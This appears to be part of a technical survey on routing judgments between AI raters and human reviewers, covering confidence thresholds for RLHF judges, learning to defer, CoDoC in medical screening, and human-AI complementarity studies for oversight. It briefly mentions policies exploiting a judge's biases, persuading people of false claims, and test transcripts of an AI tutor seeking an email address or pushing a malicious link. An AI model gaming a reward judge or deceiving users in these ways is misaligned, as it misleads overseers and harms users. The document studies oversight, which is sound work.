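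A good threshold can still save a lot of work. Li and colleagues put JEV, a fast judge that outputs only probabilities, in front of GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, JEV sent 31% of 1,610 comparisons to GPT-6, and the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of tasks, mostly about correctness, the pair matched GPT-6's accuracy, but JEV had to send 74% of comparisons to GPT-6. If people had been the second judge, that increase would have more than doubled their workload.

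### Letting the model decide

A simpler design would tell the model the penalties for errors and reviews and let it decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested this with eight language models. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, then chose between acting on the prediction and passing it to a person. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for an escalation, Chow's rule is to act when the chance of being right is above 75%.

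In the first test, the prompts gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for each case but did not mention costs. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. The fitted figure for two other models was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even when sure to be right. Without specified costs there is no correct threshold, but switching models could sharply change reviewers' workload. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

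The next test measured how often two models made the right choice for a cost ratio of four.

| Model | Costs not stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a task it had not trained on, but only when the prompt stated the model's accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at a cost ratio of four. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own accuracy. In RLHF no one can supply an accuracy figure for each new pair, so a threshold computed from human labels is a safer basis for routing than the model's own decision.

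### Why the guarantee weakens during training

Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from the calibration data by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and judging responses from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. Unlike those chatbots, a policy in reinforcement learning trains against the judge and moves toward responses the judge overrates.

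Suppose that 20 of the 300 kept comparisons in the worked example involve a response padded with lists. The judge disagrees with people on 10 of those 20 and on 40 of the other 280, which makes the 50 disagreements in the table. As training goes on, the policy writes more padded responses. The true disagreement rate passes 20% once they appear in more than 16% of kept comparisons, and reaches 26% if they appear in a third. The judge's confidence and coverage may not change, so the team could miss the increase. Li and colleagues found a related weakness in JEV, whose confidence was worse at identifying its errors on pairs designed to mislead by style.

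Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new kind of case using only old labels and unlabelled new cases, unless it makes assumptions about how correctness depends on the judge's input and score. In their experiments, adjusting the judge's probabilities with 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for an adjustment fitted on another task. However, 16 labels are too few for a useful guarantee, because they could certify 80% agreement only if the judge and the people never disagreed on any of them.

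A fresh sample of 500 comparisons from the current policy would restore the full guarantee, but only for that version of the policy. The sample has to be random and include confident verdicts, because labels from deferred cases alone don't show how often the kept verdicts are wrong. If three people spend two minutes on each comparison, one sample takes 50 hours of work and costs $750 at the $15 an hour that Jung and colleagues paid their annotators. Ten samples during a run would take 500 hours, which is much less than the reviewing itself. In a run the size of Xu and colleagues', with about 117,000 comparisons, 60% coverage would leave about 47,000 for people to review, or 1,560 hours of work with one reviewer each.

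Repeated calibration also makes a failure more likely. If each of ten calibrations has a 10% chance of failing, at least one will probably fail. To keep the chance of any failure during the run at 10%, each calibration would need a δ of 1%. In the worked example, that raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 and cuts coverage from 60% to 26%.

It is cheaper to keep the old threshold and have people label a random 100 of the verdicts the judge kept. If they disagree with 14 or fewer, the guarantee of 80% agreement holds for the current policy. But a judge whose true disagreement rate was still 16.7% would pass less than a third of the time, so checking a small sample often means rejecting a threshold that still meets the guarantee.

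### Agreement is not correctness

Jung and colleagues give an example comparing two answers to the question of who Nikola Tesla was. The first is "A great electrical engineer". The second is a confident paragraph that calls Tesla "she" and credits him with discovering alternating current. Mistral-7B preferred the second, as did every human annotator. Its judgment therefore counts as a success under the human-agreement guarantee, but using it in training would reward the false answer.

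If an answer key exists, the calibration labels can record correctness, and the same search limits the rate of wrong verdicts. Open-ended answers have no key. If a policy learns to persuade people of false claims, as Wen and colleagues feared, fresh human labels will contain the same mistakes as the judge's verdicts, and measured agreement may even rise.

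## CoDoC: learning when a clinician will do better than the model

An uncertainty threshold selects cases that a model is likely to get wrong, without considering whether the reviewer is likely to get them right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. An uncertainty rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's answer.

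Learning to defer trains the router on the reviewer's past decisions as well as the model's. CoDoC, a system from Google and Google DeepMind, applies this idea to screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. The evidence for this approach comes from classification tasks, many with simulated reviewers, and from stored medical records. None of this work involved training a policy.

### Counting the reviewer's errors

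Learning to defer minimises the errors of the model and the reviewer together. The system loss on one case is

- the model's error, if the system keeps the case
- the reviewer's error + c, if the system defers it

where an error counts as 1, a right answer counts as 0 and c is the price of a review. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the average loss is lowest under the version of Chow's rule that counts the reviewer's mistakes: defer whenever the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than c. A wrong routing decision costs only the gap between that difference and c, so mistakes on close calls do little harm.

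Suppose a pharmacist has time to review two of the following four comparisons between answers. The numbers are invented.

| Subject of the answers | Reward model's chance of being right | Pharmacist's chance of being right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra proof | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| Two jokes | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Dose of a medicine | 75% | 95% | 20 points |
| Side effects of a medicine | 85% | 97% | 12 points |

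The uncertainty rule sends the pharmacist the proof and the jokes, which raises the expected number of errors from 1.25 to 1.30. The learned rule sends the two questions about medicines, which lowers it from 1.25 to 0.93. If each review must lower the expected number of errors by at least 0.15 to be worthwhile, the rule should send only the question about the dose.

An uncertainty threshold works as well as the learned rule when the cases the model is less confident about are also the ones that gain more from review. This happens, for example, when the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which a threshold can fail: the reviewer is a specialist, like the pharmacist; the labels are too noisy for anyone to predict well; or the cases have changed since training, so the model's confidence is no longer reliable.

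### Training a model with its reviewer in mind

Madras and colleagues trained models to predict whether defendants would reoffend and whether patients had other serious illnesses. Records of real decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated the reviewer with a second model that had extra information. In one test they reversed 30% of this reviewer's decisions about defendants younger than average, or about male patients, to make it unreliable for those groups.

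The reviewer was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone, which is known as complementarity. The router achieved this by deferring more of the cases on which the reviewer was reliable. It did better at every deferral rate than a router trained with a fixed penalty for each deferral.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, applied a version of this training method to image recognition and found that the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same, so deferring seemed worse than classifying for every image.

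They proposed a different loss. Training can't minimise the system loss directly, because a count of errors changes in jumps and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. A surrogate loss is a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag's version gives the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary labels, and all the outputs add up to 1:

loss = −log(output for the correct label) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "defer")

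The second term rewards a high "defer" output only on cases the reviewer got right. If q is the reviewer's chance of being right, the loss is lowest when

output for a label = probability of that label / (1 + q)

output for "defer" = q / (1 + q)

For the dose question, the label outputs would be 0.75 / 1.95 = 0.38 and 0.25 / 1.95 = 0.13, and the "defer" output 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.49. "Defer" is highest, so the case goes to the pharmacist. For the algebra proof, the outputs would be 0.37 and 0.30 for the labels and 0.33 for "defer", so the reward model judges it. Picking the highest output therefore reproduces the optimal rule when reviews are free.

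This result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to produce the ideal outputs. With a restricted class of models, training with the earlier losses could fail to find a perfect combination of classifier and router even if one existed. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses this case. Other researchers have extended the loss to choosing among several reviewers, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes.

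### Joint training or a separate router

Training the classifier and router together lets the classifier concentrate on cases the reviewer finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with artificial data in two groups, one of which the simulated reviewer classified as well as possible. Both systems could draw only straight boundaries, so neither could fit both groups well. When the loss ignored the label on examples the reviewer got right, joint training was on average 6.4 points more accurate than training separate models of the label and the reviewer. With the standard loss, the two approaches performed about the same.

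Joint training also helped when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who could recognise only five of ten kinds of object, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate models.

Another test simulated an average human annotator from real crowdsourced labels. The annotator alone was right on 95.2% of images.

| System | Accuracy | Images sent to the annotator |
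|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 48% |
| Separate models | 95.1% | 21% |

Joint training was more accurate but used more than twice as many reviews. The test did not penalize either system for using reviews, so it does not show which would be better if reviews were penalized.

Combining a classifier with a reviewer can also be less fair than using either alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but 0.45 when a router used separate confidence scores to divide the tweets between them.

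*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a penalty for each review to joint training makes the surrogate loss push up the outputs for wrong labels. With 100 possible labels and a penalty of 0.1, the ideal output for a label that is certainly correct drops to 10% on cases the reviewer gets wrong. With only two possible verdicts, the same formula gives 92%, so a pairwise reward model should be affected much less.

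Their solution is to train without a penalty for requesting a review and add the penalty afterwards, when the router compares the two chances of error. This requires an accurate estimate of the reviewer's chance of being right, which the "defer" output may not provide. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* shows that the estimate may not even be a valid probability. For example, if the output is 0.6, solving the formula above for q gives the reviewer a 150% chance of being right. The paper replaces the shared outputs with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and one for the reviewer.

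Training only a router and leaving the model unchanged is often easier. If the model and the reviewer are both right or both wrong about a case, the choice between them does not affect accuracy. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with a fixed model, one reviewer and no penalty for requesting a review, the router needs to learn only from cases where either the model or the reviewer is right, but not both. Any ordinary classifier can serve as the router. But a fixed model cannot specialize in cases the reviewer finds hard.

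### How CoDoC decides

CoDoC stands for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2023. They designed it for diagnostic models that hospitals cannot retrain, because of regulation or because another company owns them. It needs three pieces of information about each past case:

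- the diagnostic model's score, from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is)
- the clinician's decision
- the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy

CoDoC does not take the medical image as input. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred past cases are typically enough to train it.

The diagnostic model has a cut-off score, above which it reports disease. Below the cut-off, deferral has two possible effects: the clinician may catch a disease the model missed or may raise a false alarm. In simplified form, the advantage of deferring at a given score is

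advantage = λ × share of all patients with the disease who have this score and whom clinicians would catch − (1 − λ) × share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom clinicians would wrongly flag

The constant λ sets the balance between sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. For scores above the cut-off, the calculation compares the false alarms clinicians would cancel with the diseases they would miss. CoDoC defers to clinicians wherever the advantage is positive.

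Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model's score is about 0.3, below its cut-off. If 3% of women with cancer both get such a score and would have their cancer spotted by a clinician, and 1% of healthy women both get such a score and would be wrongly flagged by a clinician, the advantage is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point, so CoDoC defers. If the figures for a score of about 0.05 are 0.2% and 2%, the advantage is −0.9 points, so CoDoC keeps the model's "no cancer" result. CoDoC often defers on a band of middling scores and lets the model decide cases at both ends.

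Few women in a screening programme have cancer, so counting past cases at each score gives estimates that vary erratically from one score to the next. Several deferral regions may then perform equally well on past cases but differently on new ones. CoDoC smooths the estimates by spreading each past case over nearby scores, and uses a separate set of cases to choose how much to smooth. This gave nearly the same results as searching directly for the best thresholds on large datasets, and better results on a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

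Relying on a single score limits CoDoC. Madras and colleagues noted that a router based only on the model's output could not adapt to their unreliable reviewer, because it had no information about who the defendant or patient was. Likewise, CoDoC can respond to a clinician's strengths only if they vary with the score. They did to some extent in the UK data, where CoDoC deferred more women over 70 without knowing their age. The model was much worse than clinicians at clearing healthy women in that group.

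### Breast cancer screening

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two clinicians normally read each mammogram, and a further opinion may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tried sending deferred cases either to this double-reading process or to a single reader.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
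|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with a single reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The table implies a smaller reduction in false positives, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, or about 20%. The workload fell from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7, so CoDoC deferred about a third of the women's cases to clinicians.

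The single-reader version needed only 0.15 readings per woman, and Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading. But its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. The study treated a loss of up to 5 points as acceptable when testing whether one system was no worse than another, but a screening programme might well find that loss too large.

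CoDoC also worked with a different diagnostic model and 7,074 breast exams from New York. Specificity rose from 84.5% for a single clinician to 90.9% with CoDoC, sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, and clinicians read 53% fewer exams. But the test set contained only about 30 exams with cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about 3 points.

CoDoC also helped clinicians whose decisions it had not used in training, raising their sensitivity by an average of 5.4 points and their specificity by 0.9 points. This suggests that CoDoC learned something general about when clinicians do better than the model, although CoDoC would need checking if reviewers' skill changed over time.

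### Tuberculosis screening

The tuberculosis study used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, half for training CoDoC and half for testing it. A suspicious-looking X-ray leads to a more expensive laboratory test, so the aim was to avoid unnecessary laboratory tests. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. Dvijotham and colleagues combined the radiologists' decisions with scores from five commercial models.

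| Model | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity alone | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

CoDoC reduced false positives by roughly 5–15% for models 1, 2 and 3, sending between a quarter and a third of the X-rays to radiologists. The apparent gains for models 4 and 5 came with a larger loss of sensitivity. Raising a model's own cut-off similarly lowers both false positives and sensitivity, without any radiologist, and Dvijotham and colleagues do not count these two results as improvements.

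They then checked whether a better router could have helped models 4 and 5. They let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral regions and trained it on the test cases themselves, which gives the best result that any rule based on the score could achieve. Even this router hardly improved on the models alone, which means that at almost every score the model was at least as good a choice as the radiologist. A router with access to the X-ray might still find cases that radiologists judge better. A team could run the same check before hiring reviewers to see whether routing by score could help.

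### Tests with clinicians at work

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC only on past cases. When CoDoC deferred a case, they looked up the clinicians' original decision instead of sending the case to a clinician. The original readers saw difficult mammograms mixed in with many easy ones. Because a reader in a live system would see mostly difficult ones and might know that a model had been unsure, that reader's accuracy could be higher or lower than in the records.

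No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have been published. The closest is a Spanish trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, of 31,301 women. A model gave each breast exam a risk score from 1 to 10. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the system cleared exams scoring 1 to 7 without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial compared this approach with standard double reading of the same women's exams.

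The AI strategy found about 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. About two-thirds of the exams did not need to be read by a radiologist. This is good evidence that a model can safely take over many readings in practice. The study does not test learning to defer, because the router used only the risk of cancer and did not estimate whether radiologists would do better than the model. The same is true of MASAI, a Swedish trial in which AI sorted mammograms for one or two readers (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026).

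### What a reward-model version would need

A version of CoDoC for RLHF would need a set of comparisons, each with the reward model's confidence, a reviewer's verdict and a trusted label. The trusted label has to be more reliable than the reviewer's verdict and independent of it. It could come from an answer key, an expert with plenty of time or, if the aim is to predict what most people prefer, a large panel.

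Most preference datasets have only one human label per pair and no separate record of the correct answer. If that label were used as both the reviewer's judgment and the correct answer, the reviewer would always appear to be right, and the learned rule would be an ordinary uncertainty threshold.

Trusted labels are expensive, but a team would need them only for the comparisons on which the reward model and the reviewer disagree. When the two agree, a review changes nothing, whatever the right answer is. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, provided there are two possible verdicts and no ties, and a trusted label shows which. In the following invented example, the reward model and a reviewer both judge 1,000 comparisons, and a panel then supplies trusted labels for the 250 on which they disagree.

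| Reward model's confidence | Comparisons | Disagreements | Reviewer right | Reward model right | Net gain per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 90 | 43 | 47 | −2 |
| 60–80% | 300 | 90 | 66 | 24 | 14 |
| 80–100% | 500 | 70 | 41 | 29 | 2.4 |

The reviewer is most useful in the middle group. In the least certain group, where many pairs are divisive, the reviewer does no better than the reward model. With time for 300 reviews, a learned router would send the reviewer the middle group and correct a net 42 errors. An uncertainty threshold would send all 200 of the least certain pairs and the 100 least certain from the middle group, and correct a net of about 10 errors.

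A split of 66 to 24 is clear evidence in the reviewer's favour, but with numbers this small, splits of 43 to 47 and 41 to 29 could easily be chance. At this rate, the few hundred cases that Dvijotham and Cemgil recommend would contain fewer than a hundred disagreements, spread over all levels of confidence.

A team could also give the router other inputs besides the confidence score. Given the subject of the prompt, for example, the router could learn to send the pharmacist questions about medicines but not algebra. It would need more disagreements to learn from for each input added.

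Reviewers should judge the router's training comparisons under the same time limits as in the run, since how well they judge in ten minutes is a poor guide to how well they judge in two. The comparisons should also come from the current policy, because a router trained only at the start could keep sending reviewers cases they no longer judge better than the reward model does.

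## Two tests of human raters on cases an AI rater is unsure about

The CoDoC tests used decisions that clinicians had already made. Two other studies recruited people and compared them with an AI on the cases the AI was unsure about. In the first, on fact-checking, sending those cases to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. In the second, on more varied tasks, the gain was only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

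Both studies measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and neither involved training a policy. Rishub Jain was a lead author of both, so the studies are not fully independent.

### Fact-checking with a confidence threshold

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

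The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on human-written fact-checks. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. It did this 50 times for every sentence, and about 33 of the 50 outputs had the right format. Its answer was the most common verdict among those outputs, and its confidence was the share of them with that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the confidence was 0.61.

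The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters were recruited online and could search the web, but had no special training in fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences. An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, but the routing result does not depend on this figure.

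Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | not used |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |

accuracy of the AI alone = (1,513 + 169) / 1,918 = 87.7%

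accuracy with routing = (1,513 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%

The gain also equals the share of sentences routed to people multiplied by how much more accurate people were than the AI on them (14.6% × 10.8 points = 1.6 points). People were less accurate than the AI overall, but the AI's accuracy dropped so sharply on these sentences that people did better.

The 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings. At 25 ratings an hour, the average across the whole set, each additional correct verdict took about two hours of human time. More than half of the AI's 236 errors were above the threshold, where no reviewer would have seen them, so even perfect reviewers could have raised the total only to 93.5%.

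Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold by comparing results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The difference should be small, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### Ten versions of the rating screen

The AI had already searched the web for every sentence, so its work might help the human raters. Its conclusions might also mislead them, because it was less accurate than they were on the 280 uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues therefore divided raters into ten groups of about 72 and varied what each group saw.

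One group saw nothing from the AI. Another saw its search results, and a third also saw its evidence, which consisted of quotations it had selected from web pages. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a debate, made up of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Every version with AI output included a warning that the output could be misleading.

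The results below are for individual raters on the 280 sentences. The paper shows the 45% only in a chart, but it can be worked out from the published numbers.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

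Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as assisted raters doing worse than unassisted ones on sentences the AI got wrong. Over-reliance also appeared when raters saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, the drop in performance was not statistically significant. Radiologists show a similar tendency, known as automation bias, when an AI suggests a diagnosis.

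Showing raters evidence without a conclusion avoided this problem. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater still has to decide what it shows. Search results alone made little difference, at 68.7%. The debate group scored 64.9%, which was not significantly different from no assistance. The debate screen had twice as much text as the next longest version, so some raters may have ignored it.

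The results for showing raters evidence are promising but not conclusive. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong. In a further test, where raters could double their pay by reaching 80% accuracy, evidence gave an advantage of only 3.5 points, which was not significant. The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict was much clearer, and it persisted when raters could earn the bonus.

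Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with search results and evidence on screen. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these votes raised the total from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, people from earlier experiments could take part, so some had more practice than the original unassisted raters. The 2-point improvement therefore combines the effects of evidence and practice.

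### Practised raters

A later wave of experiments suggests that practice helped raters a great deal. Unassisted raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, almost the same as the 75.1% that individual raters reached with evidence in the previous experiment. Some of this improvement may be due to which raters chose to return.

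Evidence no longer helped these raters, and fuller assistance made them less accurate. The table gives accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, using the majority vote on the uncertain ones.

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

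With the fullest version of the assistance on screen, individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. Raters were still more accurate than the AI alone with every version, so routing these sentences to humans remained useful even when the assistance did not help. A rating screen that tested well on new recruits could slow down and mislead the same people a few months later. To catch this, a team would need to keep some raters unassisted and compare the two groups from time to time.

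### Routing across more varied tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required searching the web, reading a long story or knowing graduate-level science. Others were puzzles, or transcripts from which the rater had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer became its final answer. Its confidence was the average confidence it stated for that answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. The unassisted human answers came from 420 people recruited online. Three of them answered each question, and the majority vote decided the answer. Participants could search the web and consult AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone.

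Xu, Dahmani and colleagues left out 300 factual questions because the AI was right on 98.3% of a test sample. They used 40% of the remainder to set the thresholds and tested the routers on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. Depending on the rule and the type of assistance, the routers kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

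A perfect router could have produced a larger gain, of up to 8.9 points, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. That share would have been about 15.5% if human and AI errors had been unrelated, but many questions were hard for both.

The AI's confidence did not predict which questions people would answer better than it did. On the 122 test questions from a low-confidence set, the AI was right on 37.7% and the human majority on 35.2%. Sending all of these to people would have lowered accuracy slightly, though picking the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 53.3%. On the transcripts of possible deception, confidence did not even predict the AI's own errors. It was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one only about half the time, which is what chance would produce.

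Some patterns were visible in the answers but not in a confidence score. In one set of transcripts, where an AI tutor might have a hidden aim, people noticed when the tutor tried to coax out a researcher's email address, while the AI rater noticed suspicious links disguised as teaching materials. On questions that required a web search, people were better at looking up a single fact, and the AI rater was better at combining several.

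### Showing people the AI's best two answers

On the low-confidence questions, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. On the 122 questions, that is one more correct answer than the AI gave.

Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had already answered correctly.

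| Questions | No assistance | AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's own answer wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, which Xu, Dahmani and colleagues describe as over-reliance. But by the stricter definition in the fact-checking study, there was no over-reliance, because assisted people did no worse than unassisted people on the cases the AI got wrong.

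This form of assistance still did little to improve routing. When a person copies a correct AI answer, the person's accuracy rises but the combined system gains nothing, since it could have used the AI's answer anyway. With majority votes, the accuracy of a perfect router fell slightly, from 53.3% to 51.6%.

In another method, an AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, asked people for help with those on which its confidence was below 0.8, and combined the results into a final answer. This worked well for questions that required several facts. But the final answer was wrong on all 17 transcripts of possible deception, because the AI had split up the topic of the conversation and left out the question about the assistant's behaviour. For one transcript, in which a tutor was trying to get someone to click a malicious link, the AI produced ten questions about gardening. A team that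 asks an AI to prepare cases for review should check that reviewers can still see the question they are supposed to answer.

### A larger follow-up

Jain later left Google DeepMind and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that studies how to combine human and AI judgment to oversee AI. Sampura led a follow-up study. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions covered deception, unsafe actions by AI agents, facts, bias and people's preferences between two replies.

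People and AI were much closer in accuracy this time. A majority of three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A perfect router's accuracy can be calculated from either side:

Sonnet's accuracy + share only people got right = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

people's accuracy + share only Sonnet got right = 62.5% + 15.5% = 78.0%

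It therefore beats the better of the two by the smaller share, 12.7 points. An actual router gains less because it fails to send people some of the questions that only they got right and sends them some that only the AI got right.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and type of assistance. On average, routing was 0.3 points less accurate than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This figure overstates routing's accuracy, because in each case they picked the rule that performed best on the test questions. Some rules helped a little. The best one for Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 68.0%.

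Routers often failed because the AI was confidently wrong. When asked whether a household robot should carry out a task, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 of the unsafe tasks, so a rule that relied on its consistency kept that answer even though the human majority was right. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one rule that combined human and AI confidence always chose the AI's answer and missed all 418 corrections people could have made.

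Shi and colleagues also tried routing by subject. They turned the patterns from the earlier study into instructions for a language model, such as to send people conversations involving emotional manipulation. This helped on one set of deception questions but lowered accuracy by about 7 points on cultural knowledge. Across all eight datasets, it scored about 1 point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They also trained a router on records of when people and a small open model had been right, an approach similar to learning to defer. With only 794 training questions, it gave no consistent gain.

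Assistance made the routing problem harder. In one version of the assistance, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order. In another, Gemini split the question into parts, as in the earlier study.

| Assistance | Human accuracy on all questions | Human accuracy on the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
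| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people became more accurate overall but corrected fewer of its errors. The number of questions that people got right and Gemini got wrong fell from about 520 to 320. A team that judged the assistance by overall human accuracy would have adopted it, even though the assistance removed more than a third of the corrections a router could have used.

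The exact size of this effect is uncertain. The records do not show that Shi and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, and on some tasks the assistants worked without web search while the comparison models had it. Sonnet's suggestions reduced human accuracy by 26 points on questions that required a web search, but this is weak evidence about the effect of assistance that includes good evidence.

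### Why the results differ

The fact-checking study and the first study of varied tasks differed in several ways at once.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu, Dahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority accuracy | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI accuracy on low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority accuracy on low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Human votes per case | 5.5 on average | 3 |
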